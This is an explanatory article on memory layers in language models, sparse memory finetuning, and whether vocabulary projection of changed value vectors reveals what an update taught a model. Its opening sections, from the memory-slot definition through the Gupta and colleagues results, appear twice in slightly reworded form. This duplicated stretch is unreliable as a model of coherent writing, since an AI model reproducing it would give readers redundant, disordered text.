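# Reading what an updated memory slot stores from its key and value vectors

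## What is a memory slot, and what changes in it when a model learns a new fact?

Some language models have a memory layer, which stores information in a very large table and reads only a few of the table's rows for each word or word-piece it processes. Each row is a memory slot. It holds two vectors, or lists of numbers, set during training: a key, which determines when the layer reads the slot, and a value, which the layer mixes into its output when it does. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could teach such a model new facts by changing only the value vectors of a few hundred slots, a procedure they named sparse memory finetuning.

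Ordinary finetuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new text, shifts nearly all of the model's parameters a little, and a reader can learn nothing from a list of a billion tiny shifts. But if an update changes only a few hundred rows, someone could go through them by hand. An auditor (a person or an AI system trying to establish what an update taught a model) might therefore hope to learn this from the rows alone, without seeing the training text. How much they can learn this way depends on what a slot contains and how its value vector changes.

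### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts by looking up a vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the stack in terms of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is a plain sum:

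new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, while the feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, which gives every token a score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because each layer only adds to the vector, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, a token's score can be split into a contribution from each layer if the scale of the final normalisation is treated as a constant. For the same reason, researchers can multiply a single stored vector by the output matrix and list the tokens it favours, a technique called vocabulary projection.

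The feed-forward layer already resembles a table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of trained numbers, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a key. Its inner product with x, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, becomes a coefficient after f, and the layer adds up the rows of V, each multiplied by its coefficient. In that 16-layer model each feed-forward layer had 4,096 such pairs, and a typical input switched on between 10% and 50% of them, so roughly 400 to 2,000 rows contributed at once.

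Because a feed-forward layer is dense, every weight takes part in processing every token, and a change to any weight can alter the model's behaviour on all later inputs (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*). Training on new material then damages old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### The memory layer, step by step

A memory layer keeps the idea of a table, makes the table far bigger and reads far less of it. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, took one or more feed-forward layers out of a transformer and put memory layers in their place. For each token the memory layer carries out the following computation, in which x is the token's incoming vector and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and the value vector of slot i:

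q = W_q x

I = the k slots with the largest q · kᵢ

pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ), with j running over I

y = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ, with i running over I

output = W₂ (y ⊙ silu(W₁ x))

The layer first multiplies x by a trained matrix W_q to get a query vector. It scores the keys against the query and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. A softmax turns those k scores into weights that sum to one, and y is the weighted sum of the corresponding value vectors, so the other slots contribute nothing.

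Before the layer's output y reaches the residual stream, the layer multiplies it dimension by dimension (written ⊙) by a second vector computed from x, the gate silu(W₁ x). The function silu(z) equals z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, so it is close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for strongly positive z. A gate entry near zero nearly removes that dimension of y, and a large one amplifies it. The memory layer's output matrix W₂ (a different matrix from the one that produces the vocabulary scores) then maps the result into the residual stream. Berges and colleagues added the gate because it consistently improved their models. The gate makes slots harder to interpret, because the same value vector can have different effects on two tokens whose gates differ.

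The experiments that introduced sparse memory finetuning used a base model of 1.3 billion parameters with 22 layers and a single memory layer, at layer 12. The memory table had about one million slots, each with a value vector of 1,024 numbers, adding roughly a billion parameters. For every token, four searches, or heads, each kept their 32 best slots, for a total of 128 reads. That is about 0.01% of the table, compared with the 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues measured in feed-forward layers.

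Memory layers are appealing largely because of how they handle factual knowledge. Berges and colleagues argue that many things a language model has to learn are simple associations, such as a celebrity's birthday or a country's capital, and that a lookup table suits these better than a dense matrix. Their results support this. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, a 1.3-billion-parameter model answered 7.8% correctly without memory, 13.7% with one million slots, and 20.8% with 64 million. The last figure is not far from the 25.1% scored by a 7-billion-parameter model trained with about ten times as much computation. In these larger experiments, three layers of the model read from one shared table, so one slot could be used at three depths. The finetuning experiments avoid this complication by using a single memory layer.

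### Finding 32 keys among a million

Comparing each query with a million keys would take far too much computation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by building each key from two half-keys, one from each of two short lists. With 1,024 half-keys in each list, there are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 possible pairs, and each pair is the key of one slot. The model stores 2,048 half-keys instead of a million full keys.

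The search splits the query in two as well. It scores the first half against the first list and the second half against the second list, and a full key's score is the sum of its two half-scores. For example, suppose a table has nine slots, one for each pairing of the half-keys a₁, a₂, a₃ with b₁, b₂, b₃, and the layer retrieves the best two. The first half of the query scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 against the a's, and the second half scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 against the b's. The search keeps the best two from each list (a₁ and a₃, b₂ and b₃) and adds their scores to get 1.6 for a₁b₂, 1.3 for a₁b₃, 1.2 for a₃b₂ and 0.9 for a₃b₃. It selects a₁b₂ and a₁b₃, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

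The shortcut finds the same k best full keys as an exhaustive search. A full key that uses a half-key outside the k best in its list can't be among them, because pairing each of those k better half-keys with the same partner gives k full keys with higher scores. In the million-slot table with k = 32, the search needs 2,048 half-length comparisons and 1,024 additions for each head, about a thousandth of the work of an exhaustive search.

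Two features of this design matter for reading a slot. Each half-key forms part of the keys of 1,024 slots, so changing one half-key would change the keys of all of them. In the design of Lample and colleagues, each head also has its own half-keys and its own way of computing a query, while all heads share the value vectors. A slot in a four-head layer therefore has one value vector and four keys, and quite different texts may retrieve it through different heads.

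### How sparse memory finetuning changes a slot

Suppose the new fact is that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was named Vienna. The researchers turned such a fact into a statement and filled a batch, the set of texts that the model processes in one training step, with paraphrases of it, so each step taught the model one fact. The layer reads between a thousand and a hundred thousand different slots for such a batch, and most of them have nothing to do with cats or sitcoms. Many help with grammar or with predicting common words, and changing those would harm the model on all kinds of text.

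The procedure therefore has to pick out the slots that are specific to the new text, and it borrows a ranking rule from document search. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) ranks a word highly for a document if the word occurs often there and rarely in other documents. Here slots take the place of words. The score of slot i is

score(i) = c(i) / C × log((N + 1) / (df(i) + 1))

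where c(i) is the number of times the layer read slot i on the batch and C is the total number of reads on the batch. N is the number of batches of ordinary background text that the researchers ran through the model beforehand, and df(i) is the number of those in which the layer read slot i at least once.

Take a batch of 1,000 tokens, which at 128 reads per token makes C = 128,000, and a background of N = 1,000 batches. Three invented slots show how the rule behaves:

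| Slot | Reads on the batch | Background batches with a read | Share of reads × log factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 950 | 0.00703 × 0.051 | 0.00036 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 0.00156 × 5.52 | 0.0086 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.00004 × 6.91 | 0.00027 |

Slot B scores highest, by a factor of about 24. The layer read slot A most often, but it reads that slot on nearly any text, so the logarithm shrinks its score almost to zero. Slot C is as specific as possible, but the layer hardly read it on this batch.

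The procedure then takes the t slots with the highest scores, with t typically a few hundred, and trains only their value vectors. Training moves each number in the direction opposite to its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises as that number increases. In Goyal and colleagues' version, a mask sets the gradient to zero for all rows outside the chosen set. The keys, the gate, the matrices W_q, W₁ and W₂ and every other layer stay fixed. At t = 500, the training step can change 512,000 numbers out of more than two billion.

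One can write down what happens to a chosen slot. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, its value vector changes by

Δvᵢ = −η Σᵤ pᵢ(u) g(u)

where u runs over the tokens at which the layer read slot i, pᵢ(u) is the softmax weight of the slot at that token, and g(u) is the gradient of the error with respect to y, the mixture that the layer read there. This Δvᵢ is the value change, the slot's value vector after the update minus its value vector before. The formula has a consequence for the reader of slots. If the layer read two chosen slots at the same single token and nowhere else in the batch, their value changes point in exactly the same direction and differ only in length. The slots of one fact do not divide it into neat separate pieces; many of them receive more or less the same push.

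The update changes only the value vectors, so in a model with one memory layer, the layers below it compute the same hidden states for any given text as before. The queries are therefore the same, and the memory layer reads the same slots with the same weights, so the update changes only what a slot contributes when it is read. This does not hold for models with several memory layers, where a changed value in a lower layer shifts the queries in higher ones.

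Sparse memory finetuning taught the model new facts as well as full finetuning and LoRA did, but with less forgetting. LoRA trains small additional matrices alongside the original weights. After the model had learned a stream of facts from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, its score on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory finetuning.

The choice of ranking rule accounts for part of this. When the researchers ranked slots by read count alone, the model still learned the facts if they trained more than about 500 slots, but it forgot more. Forgetting also rose significantly when they computed the background counts from the TriviaQA facts themselves instead of from general web text. Goyal and colleagues proposed a different rule, which compares a slot's share of reads on the batch with its share in the background (its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler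 divergence between the two distributions). Two teams could therefore teach the same model the same sentence and get different lists of changed slots if they used different selection rules or background corpora.

The evidence is more modest outside the original setting. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added three memory layers of 16,384 slots each to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it on medical exam questions, changing 512 slots per layer at each step. Full finetuning raised exam accuracy from 34.4% to 39.8% but cut accuracy on TriviaQA, used here to test forgetting, from 25.6% to 16.3%. Sparse memory finetuning with the Kullback–Leibler rule reached 36.9% on the exam and kept TriviaQA at 25.2%. With the original TF-IDF rule it reached only 34.6%, barely above the starting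 34.4%, though it also reached 36.9% once training could adjust the overall strength of each memory layer. Replacing the feed-forward layers instead of adding memory beside them did badly on every measure.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, because Gupta and colleagues call their study work in progress and did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of an earlier stage in which they trained all the memory parameters. One difference from the original experiments may also matter. The model in those experiments had its memory throughout pretraining and could organise a million slots using a wide range of text, while the Qwen model had 50,000 chat responses with which to organise its memory.

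## What is a memory slot, and what changes in it when a model learns a new fact?

A memory layer is a part of some language models that stores information in a very large table and reads only a few of the table's rows for each word or word-piece it processes. Each row is a memory slot and holds two vectors, which are lists of numbers set by training. The key vector determines when the layer reads the slot, and the value vector is what the layer then mixes into its output. In October 2025, researchers taught such a model new facts by changing only the value vectors of a few hundred slots, a procedure they named sparse memory finetuning.

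The result matters for auditing a model's updates as well as for efficiency. Ordinary finetuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new text, slightly shifts nearly all of the model's parameters, and a reader can learn nothing from a list of a billion tiny shifts. But someone could go through a few hundred changed rows by hand. An auditor (a person or an AI system trying to establish what an update taught a model) might therefore hope to learn the content of an update from the rows, without seeing the training text. Whether that works depends on what a slot contains and how its value vector changes.

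### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts by looking up a vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the stack in terms of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is a plain sum:

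new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, while the feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, which gives every token a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, and matrix multiplication distributes over addition, a token's score can be split into a contribution from each layer if the scale of the final normalisation is treated as a constant. For the same reason, researchers can multiply a single stored vector by the output matrix and list the tokens it favours, a technique called vocabulary projection.

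The feed-forward layer already resembles a table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of trained numbers, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a key. Its inner product with x, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, becomes a coefficient after f, and the layer adds up the rows of V, each multiplied by its coefficient. In that 16-layer model each feed-forward layer had 4,096 such pairs, and a typical input switched on between 10% and 50% of them, so roughly 400 to 2,000 rows contributed at once.

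Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that every weight in a dense feed-forward layer takes part in processing every token, so changing any weight can alter the model's behaviour on all later inputs. Training on new material then damages old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### The memory layer, step by step

A memory layer keeps the idea of a table, makes the table far bigger and reads far less of it. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, took one or more feed-forward layers out of a transformer and put memory layers in their place. For each token the memory layer carries out the following computation, in which x is the token's incoming vector and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and the value vector of slot i:

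q = W_q x

I = the k slots with the largest q · kᵢ

pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ), with j running over I

y = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ, with i running over I

output = W₂ (y ⊙ silu(W₁ x))

The layer multiplies x by a trained matrix W_q to get a query. It compares the query with the keys and keeps the k best matches. A softmax over those k scores gives weights that sum to one, and y is the weighted sum of the value vectors from only those k slots.

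Before the vector y that the layer has read enters the residual stream, the layer multiplies it dimension by dimension (written ⊙) by a gate, a second vector silu(W₁ x) computed from x. The function silu(z) equals z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, so it is close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for strongly positive z. A gate entry near zero removes that dimension of y, and a large one amplifies it. The memory layer's output matrix W₂, which is separate from the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores, then maps the result into the residual stream. Berges and colleagues added the gate because it consistently improved their models. It makes slots harder to interpret, because the same value vector can have different effects on two tokens whose gates differ.

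The experiments that introduced sparse memory finetuning used a base model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers, with a single memory layer at layer 12. The memory table had about one million slots, each with a value vector of 1,024 numbers, which added roughly another billion parameters. For every token, four searches, called heads, each read their 32 best-matching slots, for a total of 128 reads. That is about 0.01% of the table, compared with the 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues measured in feed-forward layers.

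Memory layers are appealing largely because they can store facts. Berges and colleagues argue that much of what a language model has to learn consists of simple associations, such as a celebrity's birthday or a country's capital, and that a lookup table suits these better than a dense matrix. In their experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model without memory correctly answered 7.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. It answered 13.7% with one million slots and 20.8% with 64 million, close to the 25.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with about ten times as much computation. Three layers of the model read from one shared table, so the same slot could be used at three different depths. The finetuning experiments use a single memory layer, which avoids this complication.

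### Finding 32 keys among a million

Comparing each query with a million keys would take far too much computation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by building each key from two half-keys, one from each of two short lists. With 1,024 half-keys in each list, there are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 possible pairs, and each pair is the key of one slot. The model stores only the 2,048 half-keys, not the million full keys.

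The search splits the query in two as well. It scores the first half against the first list and the second half against the second list, and a full key's score is the sum of its two half-scores. For example, suppose a table has nine slots, made from half-keys a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, and k is 2. The first half of the query scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 against the a's, and the second half scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 against the b's. The search keeps the best two from each list (a₁ and a₃, b₂ and b₃) and adds up the scores for their four combinations. The sums are 1.6 for a₁b₂, 1.3 for a₁b₃, 1.2 for a₃b₂ and 0.9 for a₃b₃. The search selects the top two, a₁b₂ and a₁b₃, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

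The shortcut always finds the k best full keys. Suppose one of them used a half-key that was not among the k best in its own list. Pairing each of the k better half-keys with the same other half would then give k full keys with higher scores, a contradiction. In the million-slot table with k = 32, the search takes 2,048 half-length comparisons and 1,024 additions per head, about a thousandth of the work of an exhaustive search.

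This design complicates reading a slot. Each half-key forms part of the keys of 1,024 slots, so changing one half-key would change the keys of all of them. In Lample and colleagues' version, each head also has its own half-keys and its own way of computing a query, while all heads share the value vectors. A slot in a four-head layer therefore has one value vector and four keys, and quite different texts may retrieve it through different heads.

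### How sparse memory finetuning changes a slot

A new fact might be that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was named Vienna. The researchers taught the model one such fact per training step. They wrote the fact as a statement and filled the batch, the set of texts the model processes in that step, with paraphrases of it. The layer reads roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand slots for such a batch, and many of them have nothing to do with cats or sitcoms. Some help with grammar or with predicting common words, and changing those would make the model worse on all kinds of text.

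The procedure therefore has to pick out the slots that are specific to the new text, and it borrows a ranking rule from document search. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) ranks a word highly for a document if the word occurs often there and rarely in other documents. Here slots take the place of words. The score of slot i is

score(i) = c(i) / C × log((N + 1) / (df(i) + 1))

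where c(i) is the number of times the layer read slot i on the batch and C is the total number of reads on the batch. N is the number of batches of ordinary background text that the researchers ran through the model beforehand, and df(i) is the number of those in which the layer read slot i at least once.

Take a batch of 1,000 tokens, which at 128 reads per token makes C = 128,000, and a background of N = 1,000 batches. Three invented slots show how the rule behaves:

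| Slot | Reads on the batch | Background batches with a read | Share of reads × log factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 950 | 0.00703 × 0.051 | 0.00036 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 0.00156 × 5.52 | 0.0086 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.00004 × 6.91 | 0.00027 |

The layer read slot A most often, but it reads A on nearly any text, so the logarithm shrinks A's score almost to zero. Slot C is as specific as a slot can be, but the layer hardly read it on this batch. Slot B scores higher than both, with about 24 times A's score.

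The procedure then selects the t highest-scoring slots, typically a few hundred, and trains only their value vectors. In Goyal and colleagues' version, a mask sets the gradient (the direction and rate at which the model's error changes with each number) to zero for all rows outside the chosen set. The keys, the gate, the matrices W_q, W₁ and W₂ and all other layers stay fixed. At t = 500, a training step can change 512,000 numbers out of more than two billion.

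One can write down what happens to a chosen slot. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, its value vector changes by

Δvᵢ = −η Σᵤ pᵢ(u) g(u)

where u runs over the tokens at which the layer read slot i, pᵢ(u) is the softmax weight of the slot at that token, and g(u) is the gradient of the error with respect to y, the mixture that the layer read there. This Δvᵢ is the value change, the slot's value vector after the update minus its value vector before. If the layer read two chosen slots at the same single token and nowhere else in the batch, their value changes point in exactly the same direction and differ only in length. So there is no reason to expect the slots of one fact to divide it into neat separate pieces; many of them receive more or less the same push.

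The update changes only the value vectors, so in a model with one memory layer, the layers below it compute the same hidden states as before. On any given text, the queries are therefore the same, and the layer reads the same slots with the same weights. Only what those slots contribute can change. This does not hold for models with several memory layers, where a changed value lower down shifts the queries higher up. With one memory layer, then, the model can name the cat when someone asks only if the question retrieves some of the slots that the paraphrases retrieved. The slots that all of these texts retrieve are the fact's core set.

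Sparse memory finetuning is interesting because it taught the model new facts as well as other methods did, with much less forgetting. After the model learned a stream of facts from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, its score on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full finetuning, by 71% with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices alongside the original weights, and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning.

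The ranking rule accounts for part of this. When the researchers ranked slots by read count alone, the model still learned the facts if they trained more than about 500 slots, but it forgot more. Forgetting also rose significantly when they computed the background counts from the TriviaQA facts themselves instead of from general web text. Goyal and colleagues proposed a rule that instead compares a slot's share of reads on the batch with its share in the background (its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). So teaching the same model the same fact could change different slots, depending on the selection rule and the background corpus.

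Results outside the original setting are more modest. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added three memory layers of 16,384 slots each to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on medical exam questions, changing at most 512 slots per layer at each step. Full finetuning raised exam accuracy from 34.4% to 39.8% but cut accuracy on TriviaQA, the test of forgetting, from 25.6% to 16.3%. Sparse memory finetuning with the Kullback–Leibler rule reached 36.9% on the exam and kept TriviaQA at 25.2%. With the original TF-IDF rule, it reached only 34.6% on the exam, barely above the starting score, but it also reached 36.9% once training could adjust the overall strength of each memory layer. When memory layers replaced the feed-forward layers instead of being added beside them, the model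 gained about one point on the exam and lost five to eight on TriviaQA.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, because Gupta and colleagues call their study work in progress and did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of an earlier stage in which they trained all the memory parameters. The setup also differs notably from the original experiments, where the model had its memory throughout pretraining and could organise a million slots using a wide range of text. The Qwen model had 50,000 chat responses to do this with.

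### Locating a change and understanding it

An auditor who has both versions of the model can easily find every changed slot by subtracting one table from the other and listing the rows where the result is not zero. Some of these rows may be ones the procedure never selected, because AdamW, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes), shrinks every weight slightly at each step and can keep moving a weight after its gradient has vanished. Plain gradient descent has neither effect, and the researchers found that it also led to less forgetting. Learning one fact changes a few hundred rows, so learning a thousand facts in sequence, at 500 rows each, could change up to half a million rows, nearly half the table.

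Such a list consists of row numbers and vectors. It might show how far slot 611,203 moved in each of 1,024 dimensions, but an auditor would learn nothing about cats from it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a more demanding standard. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They divide the work into breaking the network into components, describing what each one does, and testing whether the description is right. A memory layer is already divided into slots, but these may not be the right components. Sharkey and colleagues point out that individual neurons, an equally ready-made division, turned out to respond to several unrelated things.

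An auditor can locate an update by listing the rows that differ, but understanding it means knowing what those rows now make the model do, and on which inputs. An auditor who understood the *Rising Damp* update could predict, without seeing the training text, that the model will now answer "Vienna" to a question about the cat. They could also predict which other questions the model will now answer differently.

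## What does a value vector say when it is projected onto the vocabulary?

Vocabulary projection is the quickest way to read a changed slot. It treats the slot's value vector as if it were the model's final vector. This takes one matrix multiplication and no input text, so an auditor could run it on every slot an update changed. Researchers developed the method on ordinary feed-forward layers, and most of the evidence about its reliability comes from those layers.

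### From a vector to a list of tokens

Write e_w for token w's column in the output matrix. The token's score for a value vector v is then e_w · v, and after a softmax the reader looks at the tokens at the top. Take a toy model whose vectors have two numbers and whose vocabulary has four tokens, and let the value vector be (2, 1):

| Token | Column in the output matrix | Score | Probability | Probability if v is halved | Probability if v is negated |
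|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Paris | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| the | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

A feed-forward layer scales each value vector by a coefficient that depends on the input. A positive coefficient multiplies every token's score by the same number, which changes how concentrated the probabilities are but not their order, so a reader can rank the tokens without knowing the input. A negative coefficient reverses the ranking. Coefficients cannot be negative in the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, but they can be in many newer models, where a reader has to check both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The softmax weights of a memory layer are always positive, so they never reorder a slot's tokens, but the gate can because it scales each dimension separately.

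The probabilities in the table are not predictions. The layer adds m · v, the value vector times its coefficient, to a running vector x that already favours some tokens, and the new probability of a token w is proportional to

exp(e_w · x) × exp(m · e_w · v)

so the value vector multiplies whatever the model was already inclined to say. Suppose x is (−1, −2). On its own it gives "the" a probability of 0.70 and "Vienna" 0.03. Adding the value vector (2, 1) with a coefficient of 1 brings both to 0.44. "Vienna" has gained enormously, as the list suggested it would, but whether the model says it still depends on x.

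The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists projecting feed-forward value vectors onto the vocabulary as one of the field's working tools. It gives "press", "news" and "media" as an example of a cluster that a single vector promotes.

### Matching the next word

Geva and colleagues first projected value vectors onto the vocabulary in their 2020 paper, to test whether a key detects a pattern in the text and its value vector stores what usually follows. If so, the value vector's top token should be the word that came next in the key's trigger example, the text that matches the key best. They checked this for the rows of all 16 layers. The two words almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

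With a vocabulary of about 270,000 words, chance would give 0.0004%, so the upper layers did roughly 9,000 times better, though they still failed more than 96% of the time. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single example, so a vector that promotes a dozen reasonable continuations will usually fail it. The rank of the correct next word also improved through the layers, which is consistent with the vectors carrying information about the next word that the top token alone mostly misses.

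When the projection gave a value vector's top token a high probability, that token more often matched the next word in the key's trigger examples. Geva and colleagues took the 100 value vectors with the highest top-token probabilities in the whole model, 97 of which came from layers 11 to 16, and compared each vector's top token with the next word in its key's 50 best trigger examples. For 46 of the vectors, the two matched in at least one example.

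The threshold of at least one match in fifty examples is easy to meet. A vector whose top token was "jail" met it with two. The strongest cases were mostly set phrases. The token "part" matched 92% of its vector's examples, such as texts ending in "owing in large", and "line" matched 84%, such as texts that mention a ship and end in "of the". An auditor looking for a newly taught fact needs a rarer kind of match, in which the next word depends on knowledge rather than on a set phrase.

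The same paper found that a layer's output usually depends on several value vectors together. In at least 68% of the sampled cases, the top token of the layer's output differed from the top token of every value vector in that layer. In 60% of the cases where a value vector did match the layer, the shared token was a very common word such as "the" or "of". So a reader who interpreted each value vector correctly would still often get the layer's output wrong by picking the vector with the most striking list of top tokens.

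### Matching a theme

A value vector's top tokens can be informative even when they don't name the next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined whether these tokens have something in common. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of the same 16-layer model and of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Graduate students in language processing read each vector's 30 top tokens and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promoted "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds".

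In the 16-layer model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to some pattern, and in GPT-2 about 37% did. The researchers also gave the students lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In those lists, 22.7% and 16% of the tokens belonged to a pattern, respectively, so people evidently find patterns in noise. But the patterns were of a different kind. In the 16-layer model, the students found only names in the random lists, which fill much of that model's vocabulary, and no patterns of meaning or grammar.

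Themes appeared at every depth, including the lower layers where the 2020 test found almost no agreement with the next word. Both results can hold if a typical value vector promotes a topic or a word class and other parts of the model determine the specific word. A slot that helps the model output "Vienna" might then project to a list of European cities. An auditor could use that list to narrow down what the update was about, but not to identify the exact answer.

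Single value vectors were also easier to interpret than their sum. When the students read projections of a whole layer's output, only 19.7% of tokens in the 16-layer model and 11.8% in GPT-2 fitted a theme, after the researchers excluded patterns made of punctuation and very common words. This supports reading an update one slot at a time.

Reading one list took 8.5 minutes on average, because the tokens come without context and many are word fragments or have several meanings. At that rate, a person would need about 71 hours to read the lists for the 500 slots of a single fact.

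The best evidence that these lists reflect the model's behaviour comes from an experiment on toxic language. The 2022 team spent less than five minutes looking through GPT-2's projected lists for vectors with words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed the coefficients of ten such vectors at 3, a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's predictions of ordinary text got somewhat worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 25.3. When the team used an automatic toxicity grader to pick the ten vectors instead of reading the lists, toxicity fell only to 52.7%.

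People predicted an effect from reading the lists, and the experiment produced it. The experiment gives less support to fine-grained readings of a particular row, because the prediction was broad and the researchers forced the vectors on at every step instead of waiting for the model to use them.

The same paper has a case where the list misleads. Some value vectors in the last layers promote tokens that are unlikely almost anywhere, yet they tend to be active when the model has already settled on an easy answer, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors pass that answer along unchanged, rather than making the model produce strange text as the list would imply. Together with a group that promotes very common words, they make up only 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors.

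### Projecting a change

An auditor with both versions of a model can project the change in a value vector as well as the vector itself. The closest early test of this is *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022), which extended projection from feed-forward value vectors to all of a transformer's weights, including keys and the attention matrices. Dar and colleagues left out the model's final normalisation because they found the projected token lists readable without it.

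They ran a check on the unmodified weights of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, using 60 film reviews. At each token, they took the 100 words ranked highest by the hidden state after a layer and counted how many also appeared in the top-100 lists of that layer's most active rows. The overlap was larger than with a hidden state picked at random from elsewhere, so the static lists partly reflect what the layer is doing at that token.

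They then trained the top three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new, and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. Many of the resulting lists contained sentiment words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These lists came from the feed-forward keys and the attention matrices that read the residual stream. The feed-forward value vectors and the attention output matrix, which write to the residual stream, showed no such pattern.

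This is the paper's most discouraging result for memory slots, because sparse memory finetuning changes only the value vectors. It may not carry over, though. Dar and colleagues had replaced next-word prediction with a two-way classifier, so nothing in that training pushed a layer's output towards any particular word. In sparse memory finetuning, the model learns by predicting the words of the new fact, and the push on each value vector comes from those words. The negative finding also rests on reading sampled lists, without a count of how often they made sense. Still, it shows that a training signal can be easy to see in one part of a row and invisible in the other.

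Dar and colleagues also ran the projection in reverse. They averaged the vectors of a few words on one topic, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked all feed-forward value vectors by their inner product with the average. The top of the ranking contained vectors about measurement. An auditor who suspected that an update concerned a particular company could rank the changed slots in the same way and start reading at the top.

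### Why the middle layers are harder to read

Projection treats a vector as though it went straight to the output. A vector that a layer adds halfway up the stack also passes through every layer above. If f_l is the function that later step l computes, adding v changes the score of token w by

e_w · v + Σ_l e_w · (f_l with v − f_l without v)

apart from the final normalisation. Projection gives the first term. For a vector in the last layer there is nothing more to add, and the reading is nearly exact. In the experiments that introduced sparse memory finetuning, the memory layer was layer 12 of 22, so the sum runs over ten more layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step, and its size depends on the text.

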